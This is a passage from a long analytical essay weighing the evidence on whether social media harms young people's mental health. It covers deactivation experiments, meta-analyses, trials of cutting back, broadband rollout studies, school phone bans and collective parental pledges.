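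Two of the same economists then ran a far bigger study with Meta before the 2020 presidential election, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). They recruited people who used one of the two apps for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give it up for $25 a week. A random 27% could earn $150 by staying off for six weeks, and the other 73% could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week. Because both groups were offered money to deactivate, the researchers were less likely to mistake the effect of being in a deactivation study for an effect of the app. Before and after, participants said how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious, and the researchers combined the three answers into one index.

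| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Cut in use of the app, minutes a day | 37 | 20 |
| Cut in use of all phone apps, minutes a day | 9 | about 0 |
| Improvement in the index, standard deviations | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Improvement in depression alone | 0.039 | 0.026 |

These gains are very small. Averaged over both apps and all three questions, they are equivalent to about 4 in 100 people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 of a standard deviation on average, more than four times the Facebook effect.

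Among the roughly one-quarter of participants who let the researchers track their phones, those who left Instagram spent all the freed time on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. The experiment therefore compares Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and other phone apps, and would miss any harm that all these apps have in common. Participants in the 2018 study reported moving more of their time offline, but these were their own estimates.

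Brown correctly objects in Reason that the Instagram result is not statistically significant once the researchers adjust for the number of outcomes they tested. They had 61 main outcomes, mostly political, and the more outcomes a team tests, the more likely it is that one will look significant by chance. The adjustment raises the probability of getting so large a result by chance from about 0.016 to 0.14. The adjusted figure is the right one for a reader who picked out the Instagram result because it stood out among the 61, though a reader who wanted to know about mood all along has a case for the unadjusted one. The Facebook result is significant with or without the adjustment.

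Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram had the largest gain, at 0.111. This fits the worry about Instagram and young women, but Allcott and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance, and the differences between the four age and sex groups fell just short of statistical significance.

Meta employees were among the researchers, though the outside academics took no pay and had the final say over the analysis and the text. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people Meta invited completed the study. The team also ran the usual non-experimental comparisons on its own data and found that the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. So confounding in surveys does not necessarily exaggerate the harm, as sceptics tend to assume it does.

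Court filings have also revealed details of Project Mercury, the week-long Facebook experiment that school districts accuse Meta of burying. Morris reports in *Allegations against Meta* that it began in 2019 as a study of polarisation, news habits, wellbeing and daily social interaction. Meta ran it with Nielsen, the audience measurement company. According to Haidt and Rausch, one internal researcher wrote that it "does show causal impact on social comparison", and another warned that burying the result would resemble what tobacco companies had done. Meta told reporters that it stopped the work because the method was flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*.

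Haidt and Rausch present the project as one of their exhibits but give neither the number of participants nor the size of the effects. They also describe it as sustained abstention, although it lasted only a week, and when they pooled earlier experiments they found no clear benefit from breaks of that length. The project is mainly useful as evidence about Meta's conduct. The published 2020 study is better evidence on the effect of leaving Facebook, because it lasted longer and its control group makes it less open to the objection that people felt better only because they expected to.

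### Why the pooled results differ

Most other experiments have had a few dozen to a few hundred participants, too few to detect a small effect reliably. Researchers therefore combine them in meta-analyses, which average the results and give more weight to the more precise studies. Ferguson's 2024 meta-analysis was the first to attract wide attention. He concluded that the evidence undermined the claim that using less social media would improve adolescents' mental health. Later reviews found a benefit. They include *The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025), *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025), and *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a preprint of June 2026.

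| Review | Studies | People | Outcome | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | 27 | | Many, blended | 0.088 | −0.02 to 0.20 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 | 5,544 | Wellbeing, good and bad signs | 0.17 | 0.08 to 0.27 |
| May and colleagues | 10 | 1,491 | Depression | 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.41 |
| June 2026 preprint | 35 | 7,160 | Depression | 0.22 | 0.12 to 0.32 |

The interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Ferguson's includes zero, but it also includes 0.17, the effect that Burnell's team found. Because 0.17 is slightly closer to his estimate than zero is, his data don't support zero any better than they support 0.17. His estimate is still about half of the Burnell team's because of what he combined.

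Six of Ferguson's 27 studies were laboratory sessions in which people looked at social media for a few minutes. The other 21 took place in ordinary life and lasted from a day to several weeks. *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* (Rausch and Haidt, After Babel, 2024) groups these 21 by length, using Ferguson's own effect sizes. The four studies shorter than a week averaged −0.17, meaning that people felt worse without social media. The seven one-week studies averaged 0.08, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.37. The ten that lasted two weeks or more averaged 0.16, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.26.

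Rausch and Haidt attribute the pattern to withdrawal, arguing that heavy users who quit feel irritable and low for some days, as smokers do, and benefit only afterwards. If they are right, Ferguson counted a symptom of dependence as evidence that social media is good for people. But a person who loses something useful and enjoyable will also feel worse for a few days and then get used to it, so the short studies can't show which explanation is correct.

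The way the studies fall into groups is also a problem. *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* (2024), by the independent scholar David Stein on Shores of Academia, divides the 21 real-life studies by what they measured as well as by length. The number of studies is in brackets.

| | One day | About a week | Two weeks or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured depression or anxiety | | 0.25 (4) | 0.27 (7) |
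| Measured only mood, satisfaction and the like | −0.18 (3) | −0.21 (4) | 0.04 (3) |

Among the studies that measured depression or anxiety, the length of the restriction made almost no difference. This fits poorly with the withdrawal theory, since both are supposed to be symptoms of withdrawal. The choice of outcome explains more of the gap than length does, though each of these groups of studies is too small to support a firm conclusion. The larger reviews have mixed results on length. The June 2026 preprint found that longer restrictions helped depression more, and *Am I Happier Without You?* (Liu, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), a review of 20 trials, also found that length mattered for negative symptoms. May's team found no significant effect of length, and Burnell's team found no consistent effect.

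Stein also alleges plain errors. The study that counted most strongly in favour of social media in Ferguson's list was by Andrew Lepp of Kent State University, and Stein argues that it found the opposite. Lepp agreed with Stein and urged Ferguson to answer. Ferguson replied that he was comfortable with his interpretation. Ferguson's confidence interval only just included zero, so correcting one large mistake could have been enough to exclude zero.

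Haidt and Rausch count 16 experiments with a clear measure of depression, 14 of which found improvement. If cutting back did nothing and each study were equally likely to lean either way, at least 14 would find improvement only about twice in a thousand tries. So the claim that these experiments show no effect does not hold up. But this calculation accounts only for chance. If participants tend to report feeling better because they know they are supposed to, that would make nearly all the studies lean the same way.

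The pooled figures also leave out the biggest experiment. Allcott and colleagues' 2020 study cannot be among the trials in the June 2026 preprint, because more than 31,000 people completed it, over four times as many as in all those trials combined. Its effect on depression was 0.039 for Facebook and 0.026 for Instagram, against a pooled 0.22. The effect could be smaller because participants gave up only one app, the control group also took a week off, and a single question is a blunt measure of depression, but the gap is still large. Small trials that find nothing are also less likely to be published, which would inflate a pooled average. May's team looked for signs of this and found few, but they had only ten trials to check.

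### Telling people to cut back

Several of the positive results go back to a 2018 experiment by Melissa Hunt and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. They asked students to limit Facebook, Snapchat and Instagram to ten minutes a day each for three weeks. Loneliness fell, as did depression among students who had started with high levels of it. Most other measures did not change. Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues at Carleton University in Canada tried to repeat the result in four experiments and found no benefit in any.

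According to Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*, the first three experiments covered 644 iPhone users under 30, who sent in screenshots of their phone's record of their use. They were averaging nearly three hours a day on social media. Most of those told to cut back had a limit of 30 minutes a day for three weeks. Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, describes variations, including one group that interacted only with people they knew in real life and another that limited the apps they thought affected their mental health most.

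Hardly anyone kept to the limit. Of the 346 people with a time limit who gave later data, only 10% stayed under 30 minutes a day in at least one week. In the fourth experiment, with 229 people, the researchers raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders. More than half of those with the limit did not meet it on any of the 21 days, and only two people met it every day. Use in that group did not end up significantly lower than in the control group.

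How useful these experiments are depends on which effect one wants to estimate. They are good tests of telling young adults to use social media less, and they show that this advice does little. All four were preregistered, and phones recorded participants' use. Ferguson had predicted that preregistered studies would find smaller effects.

They provide much less evidence about the effect of cutting back. Dolan reports that participants given limits in the first three experiments cut their use by roughly 12 to 29 minutes a day, though they were told to cut about 150. If the benefit is proportional to the minutes given up, and the full cut produces a gain of 0.22, these participants should have gained only 0.02 to 0.04. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.04 takes nearly 10,000 people in each group, so these experiments were too small to find it.

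If we nonetheless assume that the four experiments found exactly zero and add them to the preprint's 35 studies, weighting each study by its number of people, the pooled effect on depression drops from 0.22 to 0.20. Adding the 2020 Facebook and Instagram results in the same way lowers it to 0.07. The 0.07 figure underestimates the effect of giving up all social media, because most of the people it is based on gave up one app and switched to another. Meta-analysts also would not normally let one study dominate when the studies test such different things. But the calculation shows how much the familiar figure of about 0.2 depends on small trials.

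One trial did enforce its limit. In *Causal effects of social media use on self-esteem, mindfulness, sleep*, Maerevoet, Van de Casteele and colleagues (2025) set students' phones to shut their social media apps after 30 minutes a day for two weeks, and logged their use. They found no benefit for self-esteem, sleep or mood. But with only 67 students, the trial had a good chance of missing a small gain, and the researchers had excluded anyone with current symptoms of depression, which left less room for improvement.

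### What the participants expect

Participants know whether they have cut back, and one study of a week-long break also had no comparison group. In *Social media detox and youth mental health*, 295 of 373 young adults chose to take the break. Their symptoms of anxiety fell by 16% and of depression by 25%. These effects, 0.44 and 0.37, are about twice what the randomised trials find. Their total screen time did not fall. Ferguson told The Times that the participants knew how they were supposed to behave and probably changed their answers accordingly, according to Powers Health's *One week less on social media linked to better mental health* (2025). Mitch Prinstein, chief science officer of the American Psychological Association, took the same study as evidence for "a simple and free solution". Since nobody was randomly assigned to carry on as usual, the study can't show whether participants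 improved because of the break, because they hoped it would help, or because people who sign up in a bad week tend to feel better in the next one.

Hunt's experiment had a control group, and its members also became less anxious. The Hospitalist quotes her view that monitoring one's own use may help in itself. Neuroscience News' *Limiting Social Media Use Boosts Mental Health* reports that in a two-week trial of 230 students, even those who sometimes exceeded the 30-minute cap benefited. This could mean that a partial cut is enough, or that the daily reminders and the sense of doing something sensible caused some of the improvement.

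The worry is hard to dismiss because the effect is small enough that a little goodwill towards the researcher could produce it. On the Warwick–Edinburgh wellbeing scale, which has 14 questions with five possible answers each, a gain of 0.22 standard deviations means choosing one answer higher on one or two questions.

Expectation probably does not explain the whole effect. The 2020 election study had both groups deactivate their accounts and still found a small gain from deactivating Facebook. Its long survey was mostly about politics, so participants had less reason to guess that researchers were interested in their mood. The gain was 0.060, about a quarter of the pooled figure, and it is the best available estimate of the effect with most of the influence of expectation removed.

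The volunteers in the trials that found benefits may also be the people with the most to gain from cutting back. Christopher Davis and Gary Goldfield ran a trial of 220 distressed heavy users aged 17 to 25, in which one group was asked to keep to an hour a day for three weeks. That group's depression and anxiety fell and their sleep improved. In PsyPost's *Experiment finds limiting social media use can reduce mental health issues*, Davis says that the participants already had symptoms and were willing to consider cutting back, and that he and his colleague are not claiming that social media is bad for mental health. *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* (Dolan, 2026) describes a similar result for loneliness among young adults with symptoms. Howard, whose four experiments found no effect, also thinks that people who are distressed by social media or want to change may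 benefit. A doctor could reasonably suggest an hour a day to such a patient, but the results are weaker evidence of what would happen to everyone else.

### From an average gain to a third fewer cases

Haidt and Rausch use the reduction experiments to estimate how a population-wide cut in social media use would affect depression. On the Warwick–Edinburgh scale, a gain of 0.22 standard deviations, or 1.54 points, would move the cutoff for probable depression, a score of 41, from 1.43 to 1.65 standard deviations below the mean. The share of people scoring below the cutoff would fall by about a third, from 7.7% to 5.0%. Going back to normal use would raise that share by about half.

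The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Share below 41 |
|---|---|
| No change in social media use | 7.7% |
| Everyone gains 0.22, as Haidt and Rausch assume | 5.0% |
| Everyone gains 0.17, Burnell and colleagues' overall estimate | 5.5% |
| Everyone gains 0.06, the effect of leaving Facebook in 2020 | 6.8% |
| One person in ten, at any level of wellbeing, gains 15.4 points and the rest gain nothing | 6.9% |

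Haidt and Rausch's effect size of 0.22 is open to question. It covers one group of outcomes from the same 32 trials that gave Burnell and colleagues 0.17 across all outcomes. Burnell and colleagues call this weak support for restricting social media. If the result of the largest experiment is used, the fall in depression shrinks from a third to about a tenth.

The next assumption is that everyone gains equally. In the last row of the table the average gain is still 1.54 points, but all of it goes to a tenth of the population scattered across the scale. Most of them were not near the cutoff, and the fall is again about a tenth. If the gain went instead to the people with the lowest scores, the fall would be much larger than a third. The evidence is mixed on who gains most. Hunt's depressed students gained most, as did the unhappier participants in the 2018 Facebook study, but in the far larger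 2020 study people who started with a poor mood gained no more than others.

A one-third drop in the number of people scoring below the cutoff of 41 does not mean that a third of depressed people recovered. A score below 41 is a screening result, not a diagnosis. If everyone gains 1.54 points, the only people who cross the cutoff are those who were already within 1.54 points of it, and they feel only very slightly better. Someone who scored 30 now scores 31.5 and still counts as depressed.

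It also matters who cuts back. Participants in Burnell's trials were 23 on average, 70% were female, and all had agreed to restrict their use. A whole population includes people who barely use social media and have little to give up, and others who would ignore the advice, as the Carleton participants did. The June 2026 preprint accounts for the share of people who use social media and estimates that a short-term worldwide reduction could prevent 17.5% of cases of depressive symptoms. That is about half of Haidt and Rausch's figure, even though the preprint's estimate of the effect on depression is also 0.22.

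No one has shown that the benefit of two weeks off Instagram lasts through the following month. Haidt and Rausch point out that the gain from two weeks of reduced use is as large as the estimated effect of childhood maltreatment on depression, but the effects of maltreatment last for years. The gain from cutting back might fade as the novelty wears off, or grow if people use the time to sleep more and see friends. The longest experiment here ran for six weeks, which is too short to show which.

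Haidt and Rausch would answer that their estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because it counts only what a person gains by cutting back alone. If everyone cut back together, more friends would be free to meet in person. That may be true, but trials in which one person quits while everyone else stays cannot test it.

### Teenagers whose friends stay online

All of Burnell's 32 trials used college students or adults, so they don't show whether a 13-year-old would gain more than a 23-year-old, because she is at a more sensitive age, or less, because her friendships depend more on group chats. The British government has begun to study younger teenagers, starting with interviews.

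For *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), Savanta interviewed 309 people aged 13 to 17 and their parents before and after a month of restrictions on Snapchat, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, X and Reddit in May 2026. One group had 15 minutes a day on each app, another had a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., a third deleted the apps, and a fourth changed nothing. Savanta assigned participants to groups by preference rather than at random, and some who could not tolerate their own restriction followed a different one. Savanta did not measure use, and the month included half-term and good weather. The report states that it cannot establish cause.

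The study is useful for showing how households respond to limits on social media. Families found the curfew easiest to enforce, and teenagers in that group most consistently reported better sleep, though many moved their scrolling to earlier in the evening or first thing in the morning. Those who deleted the apps said they concentrated better, after a first week that some parents compared to withdrawal, but they also lost the most contact with friends. The 15-minute limit was too short for a conversation, and teenagers followed it least. In every group, teenagers got round the rules with old phones, laptops and messaging apps.

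Their friends were still online, which Savanta notes probably made the sense of exclusion worse than it would be under a rule that applied to everyone. Nearly every experiment described above has the same limitation, so the results could understate the benefit of a general restriction. They could also overstate it, because a student who quits alone can still get news by text from friends who follow it on Instagram, and under a general restriction those friends would be off Instagram too.

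The IRL Trial, led by the Born in Bradford research programme in northern England, should help to settle this. It is a randomised trial in schools that restricts social media for entire classes, so that a pupil's classmates cut back too. As of July 2026 it was forthcoming. It will have limits, because pupils will know which group they are in and will have friends outside their class. Classmates also resemble one another, so a class of 30 provides less information than 30 unrelated teenagers would, and the trial needs many classes to detect a small effect. But it studies the right age group and makes the right comparison. If its pupils gain clearly more than the adults who quit alone, Haidt and Rausch's argument about groups will have its first experimental support. If they keep to the limits and gain nothing, it will be hard to attribute the lack of benefit to friends who stayed online.

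## Whole populations: internet rollouts, national trends and age limits

Nearly every experiment on cutting back on social media has asked one person to leave a platform while their friends stay. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that tested how much that matters by asking more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on it. The experiment was first published in full as *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025).

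### What students would pay to switch off a campus

Each student named the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers would then pick an amount at random and offer it only to students who had asked for that much or less. Students had no reason to exaggerate, because asking for too much could only lose them an offer they would have accepted. The researchers also asked what price students would want if other participants on campus were asked to deactivate too, and what it would be worth to them if all the participants, themselves included, deactivated.

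| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To quit while others stay | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| To quit when others are also asked to quit | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| For everyone taking part to go offline together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

Haidt and Rausch quote an earlier figure of $59 for TikTok.

These answers put a dollar value on being left out. The average TikTok user values being on the app $55 a month more than being off it while everyone else stays, and values a campus where nobody uses it $24 a month more than the current situation. Being the only person off TikTok is therefore $79 a month worse for her than a campus without it. The equivalent figure for Instagram is $53. Free products are usually valued by asking how much people would need to be paid to give them up, and by that measure both apps look valuable. Bursztyn and colleagues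 call the result a product market trap, in which people feel pressed to use a product they would prefer did not exist.

Most students who did not use the apps would also pay something to have them switched off on campus (83% for TikTok, 56% for Instagram). Among users who wanted an app gone, the most common reason they gave for staying on it was fear of missing out (40% for TikTok, 76% for Instagram). By comparison, only 5% of students wanted to live without a maps app.

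Users disagreed more than the averages show. Only 46% of Instagram users would pay to be rid of the app, but they would pay enough to pull the average below zero. The two ways of asking also ranked the apps in opposite orders. When the researchers asked users directly, 57% of those on Instagram and 33% of those on TikTok preferred a world without the app. But 60% of TikTok users would pay for the campus to switch it off, so at least a quarter of TikTok users would pay for a month without an app they did not want to abolish. They may have wanted only a temporary break.

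The experiment did not measure mental health, so a student who would pay $24 to be free of TikTok may find it irritating but be in good mental health. The students were adults, and their friends from home would not have gone offline with them for the month. Their answers are good evidence that people can keep using a platform without being better off for it. They are also the best evidence so far that some young people would gain more from a collective rule than from quitting alone.

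### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Natural experiments can show whether a platform changes the health of a whole community. Facebook launched at Harvard in February 2004, spread from college to college and opened to the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) matched Facebook's launch dates at 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national student health survey.

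Their method is called difference-in-differences. As an invented example, suppose 20% of students at one college are depressed before Facebook arrives and 24% afterwards. At a college that doesn't have Facebook yet, the figure rises from 15% to 17% over the same months. If depression would have risen by the same 2 points at both colleges without Facebook, an assumption called parallel trends, then Facebook caused the other 2 points of the rise at the first college.

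Using this approach, Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which they put at about 22% of the effect of losing a job. This is equivalent to 27 students in every 100 having depression, up from 25. The researchers could convert index scores into depression rates because about 500 students had answered both the survey questions and clinical screening questionnaires. The share of students who said depression or anxiety had hurt their academic work also rose by 3 percentage points, from a base of 13%.

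The harm was greatest for students who might see themselves as worse off than their classmates, such as those living off campus or carrying credit card debt. After Facebook arrived, students thought their classmates drank more, although reported drinking hardly changed. Braghieri and colleagues conclude that students compared themselves with a flattering selection of other people's lives.

They also tested whether Facebook had only made students more willing to admit distress. If so, they would have expected fewer students to skip the mental health questions and more to report other stigmatised things, such as sexual assault or drug use, but they found neither change.

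The most serious criticism came from Dean Eckles, a researcher who discloses that he has worked for Facebook and Twitter. Eckles (2023) points out in *thefacebook and mental health trends* that Facebook reached Harvard and other elite universities first and community colleges last, so the study depends on comparing very different students. The earliest group already had worse mental health than the latest, by about as much as the effect that Braghieri and colleagues attribute to Facebook.

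This matters because nobody knows whether depression in two such different groups would have risen by the same number of points or by the same percentage. In the invented example, depression at the waiting college rose by 2 points, or 13%. A 13% rise at the first college would have taken it from 20% to 22.7%, leaving Facebook responsible for 1.3 points instead of 2. When the researchers leave out the earliest colleges, the estimate falls from 0.085 to 0.059, and its margin of error includes both zero and the original figure. They reply that students at these colleges had been exposed longest and may have included more vulnerable people, so leaving them out could understate the effect.

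A separate test in the study avoids Eckles's objection by comparing students at the same college in the same survey who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time. Longer exposure went with worse mental health, for up to two and a half years. Eckles did not assess this test but says it has its own weaknesses. In Science News' *Social media harms teens' mental health, mounting evidence shows. What now?*, the economist Scott Cunningham calls the study "the crown jewel" of the causal evidence. He has also noted that the standard method of a few years earlier would have found no effect in the same data. Economists now think that method is biased when places adopt something at different times.

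The effect is a little larger than the 0.060 gain from leaving Facebook in the 2020 election experiment, as one would expect if harm grows when a whole group is online. It is less than half the 0.22 gain found in small trials of cutting back. Both comparisons are rough, because the Facebook of 2004 had profiles and friends but no feed, and students used it on computers.

### Fast internet, region by region

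Research on younger people relies mostly on the spread of fast internet. Wealthy towns tend to get it first, so researchers look for something other than wealth that determined which towns were connected early. In Italy, this was each town's distance from a type of telephone exchange built long before the internet. According to Columbia Business School, four economists combined these distances with hospital records for 2001 to 2013. In *High Speed Internet and the Widening Gender Gap in Adolescent Mental Health*, Arenas-Arroyo, Fernandez-Kranz and Nollenberger (2022) used the uneven spread of fibre-optic lines in Spain, a pattern they say reflected the history of the main telephone company more than local incomes.

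Kathryn Johnson co-wrote two American studies that seem at first to disagree. They are *Broadband Internet Access, Economic Growth, and Wellbeing* (Johnson and Persico, 2024) and *Broadband Internet Access and Adolescent Mental Health in the U.S.* (Churchill and Johnson, 2026), which used surveys of adolescents.

| Country and years | Who | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2001–2013 | Born 1985–1995 | Over 20% more likely to go to hospital with a mental health problem in a year, with full broadband against none |
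| Italy, 2001–2013 | Born 1974–1984 | No meaningful change |
| Spain, 2007–2019 | Ages 15–19 | 13.3% more mental health cases for each standard deviation of fibre use, all among girls |
| United States, 2000–2008 | All ages | 1% fewer suicides for each 10% increase in access |
| United States, 2009–2019 | Adolescents | 9.3% to 16.5% more suicidal thoughts for each standard deviation of access |

*The internet and children's psychological wellbeing* (2020) used neighbourhood broadband speeds to study more than 6,300 children in England between 2012 and 2017. Faster broadband was associated with lower wellbeing in several areas of life, most of all in how children felt about their appearance. In Germany, Golin's *The effect of broadband Internet on the gender gap in mental health* (2022) linked broadband to worse mental health among women, mainly those aged 17 to 30, but not among men.

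The American suicide study is compatible with the others. The fall in suicides was concentrated at ages 25 to 64, and Johnson and Persico found that broadband brought jobs and reduced poverty. They calculate that lower unemployment would account for a fall of about 0.3%, less than a third of the total, so other benefits must have helped too. They found no significant effect among people too young or too old to work. Broadband could therefore have helped parents find work and still harmed their children's mental health ten years later. Johnson and Persico also tested Facebook's college rollout and found no effect on suicides, though they note that suicide is so rare at student age that a real effect on mental health might not show up in the data.

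More young people may have gone to hospital because they had read about mental illness online and recognised it in themselves. But Donati, Durante and colleagues (2022) found similar results in Italy for compulsory admissions and self-harm, which depend less on whether a patient decides to seek help. In Spain, adolescent suicides also rose.

### Whether fast internet stands for social media

All of these broadband studies measure internet connections, so using them as evidence against Instagram or TikTok means assuming that faster connections affected teenagers through social media.

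The Italian records begin three years before Facebook existed, and the damage there appears with both home broadband and mobile internet. Columbia Business School concludes that the effects "go beyond individual platforms". In Spain, fibre replaced slower broadband, so teenagers mainly gained the speed to watch video. Instagram became popular there in 2012 and TikTok in 2017, but Netflix and HBO also arrived, in 2015. Arenas-Arroyo and colleagues also cite British research finding that access to digital television worsened children's habits and mental health. Television has no likes or followers, so some of the harm may come from any screen use that keeps a child indoors and up late.

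Some evidence also points to social media. In Spain, fibre broadband increased compulsive internet use among girls and cut their sleep, homework and time with family and friends, but had no such effects among boys. Churchill and Johnson found more cyberbullying and body dissatisfaction among American girls, and too little sleep among boys. Instagram is a more plausible cause of worries about appearance than Netflix. But Arenas-Arroyo and colleagues found no effect on online bullying in Spain.

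The broadband studies are good evidence that fast internet harmed many adolescent girls, but they do not measure how much of that harm came from social media. This matters for an age limit because a 14-year-old without a TikTok account still has fast internet and streaming services.

### What rose, when and for whom

Mental health problems among children began to increase before any of today's experiments. The steepest increases have been in self-harm and among girls. Veramendi (2026) collects the British figures in *Smartphones and children's mental health*.

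| Group | Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, ages 8–16 | Probable mental disorder | 12.5% (2017) | 20.3% (2023) |
| England, ages 10–14 | Hospital admissions for self-harm per 100,000 | 124 (2011/12) | 307 (2021/22) |
| UK, females aged 10–24 | Suicides per 100,000 | 1.8 (2012) | 3.3 (2018) |

Suicidal behaviour among young people also rose in other countries. In the United States, hospital admissions of adolescents for suicide attempts or suicidal thoughts doubled between 2008 and 2015, according to VoxEU's *Online media and adolescent mental health crisis*. In Spain, hospital cases of self-harm and attempted suicide at ages 15 to 19 rose fivefold for girls and fourfold for boys between 2012 and 2019. When events are rare, even a large percentage increase can leave most families unaffected. The 83% rise in the British suicide figure, for example, means about 15 more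 deaths a year for every million young women and girls.

Surveys find wider but milder changes. Haidt and Rausch cite the OECD's PISA study, which tests and questions 15-year-olds around the world. Life satisfaction fell between 2015 and 2018 in 40 of the 47 places with data, and loneliness at school rose between 2012 and 2018 in 34 of 35 countries. Life satisfaction clearly rose only in South Korea. That country is one of the most connected in the world, so fast internet and smartphones alone cannot be enough to make teenagers unhappy.

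The newest American figures conflict. Meta points to the fall in teenagers' major depressive episodes between 2021 and 2024, which may only reflect recovery from the pandemic. In ProMarket's *School smartphone bans show no effect on youth mental health* (2026), the economist Henry Saffer uses a large government survey of children's health and finds that children were doing worse in 2024 than in 2016. The share showing each of seven signs of wellbeing, such as curiosity and caring about school, typically fell from about 95% to about 82%. The share who were bullied or excluded rose from about 5% to 11%. His comparison skips the worst of the pandemic, so it cannot show whether these measures were improving by 2024.

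### Other explanations for the decline

Some of the rise in diagnoses may come from changes in how doctors screen for and record mental illness. Johnson and Persico cite research by Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie, who attribute rising American rates of poor mental health to new screening practices in 2011 and new diagnostic codes in 2015. This is a strong reason to distrust American hospital records, but it cannot explain why 15-year-olds in dozens of other countries reported lower life satisfaction in PISA surveys, or why more young British women killed themselves.

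Greater awareness might also have affected surveys, if teenagers learned to describe ordinary sadness as anxiety. The PISA questions are fairly safe from this, because students don't need medical vocabulary to say they feel lonely at school. Braghieri and colleagues' tests also suggest that Facebook made students unhappier, not just more willing to say so, but those tests cover American students in 2004 to 2006, before most awareness campaigns.

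The financial crisis of 2008 is an obvious possible cause, and Odgers gives it weight. Johnson and Persico review research showing that job losses harm the mental health of adolescents in the affected places. But American unemployment fell every year from 2011 to 2019, while teenagers' mental health got worse. Growing up in a struggling family could do its damage years later, but we would then expect the decline to be worst where the recession was worst, and the PISA results are spread much more evenly than that. Odgers also lists guns and opioids, but these are mainly American problems and cannot explain what happened in Spain.

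Meta puts academic pressure first among its rival causes. In Saffer's survey, however, American children became less likely to care about doing well at school or to do their homework. This fits Meta's explanation poorly, though pressure could still have made some of them give up. The evidence for the loss of childhood independence as a cause is also indirect. Parents have given children less unsupervised time over several decades, and this is half of Haidt's own explanation in *The Anxious Generation*. A slow change alone would not produce a sharp turn around 2012, but it could have left teenagers with less to fall back on once their friends moved online.

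No rival explanation fits the timing of the trends, the sharper rise among girls and the spread across countries as well as social media does. This counts in its favour, but researchers proposed the social media explanation after seeing those trends, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Several of the rival causes could also have acted together. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook's arrival could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades, though they say this rests on relatively strong assumptions. The calculation applies the effect of a small early network to a later era of ranked video. Even if it is right, about three-quarters of the rise came from other causes or later platforms.

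### Phone bans at school

School phone bans take phones from everyone in a building at once, so they are a partial test of how well collective rules work. About two-thirds of American states have passed laws restricting phones in schools, according to Youth Policy Lab's *Did school cellphone bans work*.

The largest study, *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026), examined schools that make pupils lock their phones in pouches. It covered three years and more than 43,000 middle and high schools, most of which did not use pouches (Zaske, 2026). In schools that banned phones for the whole day, the share of pupils using them in class for non-academic purposes fell from 61% to 13%, according to Whiteboard Advisors' *What did the largest study on school cellphone bans find*. In the first year, pupils' wellbeing fell and schools disciplined them more often. By the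 third year, discipline was back to its previous level and wellbeing had risen. Average test scores hardly changed, and pupils reported no less online bullying.

The dip and recovery resemble what some reduction trials found in their first week, but took place over a school year. The survey asked how pupils felt at school, so the later gain may not extend to the evenings. Saffer (2026), in *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans*, looked at mental health more broadly, comparing 14- to 17-year-olds in states with and without bans. He found no improvement, and no sign that pupils made up the lost screen time after school. His results are preliminary because he had little data from after the bans began. In a version of the study he described in ProMarket, only three states had any.

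Veramendi also summarises studies from elsewhere, and their results are mixed too. In Norway, bans left average mental health unchanged but reduced bullying, and girls sought less psychological care and got better grades. Bans in some Spanish regions reduced bullying. The British SMART Schools study found that restrictions in school did not improve pupils' mental health and left their total daily screen time much the same.

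None of this is strong evidence about social media use late at night. A pupil who can't use her phone until half past three can still spend most of the nearly five hours a day that the average American teenager spends on these platforms, and none of the school rules restricts her accounts. A closer test will be the IRL Trial, in which whole classes will cut back together.

### Parents who delay together

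In Britain, the Smartphone Free Childhood campaign, which began in February 2024, asks the families at a school to promise together not to give their children smartphones before 14 and to delay social media until 16. By early 2026, more than 165,000 parents had signed. At one junior school in St Albans, the share of final-year pupils with a smartphone fell from 75% to 12% in a year, then to 3%, compared with 73% nationally.

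Veramendi compared 329 English primary schools where at least a fifth of families had signed with similar schools where fewer than one in twenty had. The number of pupils schools recorded as having social, emotional or mental health needs fell by about 8% relative to the comparison schools. Government disability claims for children with psychiatric conditions, which officials assess separately from schools, fell by about 6% in the same areas. This fall was larger among 5- to 10-year-olds than among teenagers, most of whom already had phones. Adult depression and recorded autism did not change, so a general improvement in those neighbourhoods is a less likely explanation.

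These are the most encouraging results for any collective restriction, but the effects may be implausibly large. If a fifth of families signed and only their children benefited, an 8% fall for the whole school would require a 40% fall among those children. If three in ten families signed, it would require a 27% fall. Only four in ten British children aged 8 and 9 own a smartphone, so many of those children would not have had one yet anyway. Unless other families' children also benefited, the effect on each child whose phone was actually delayed would have to be even larger.

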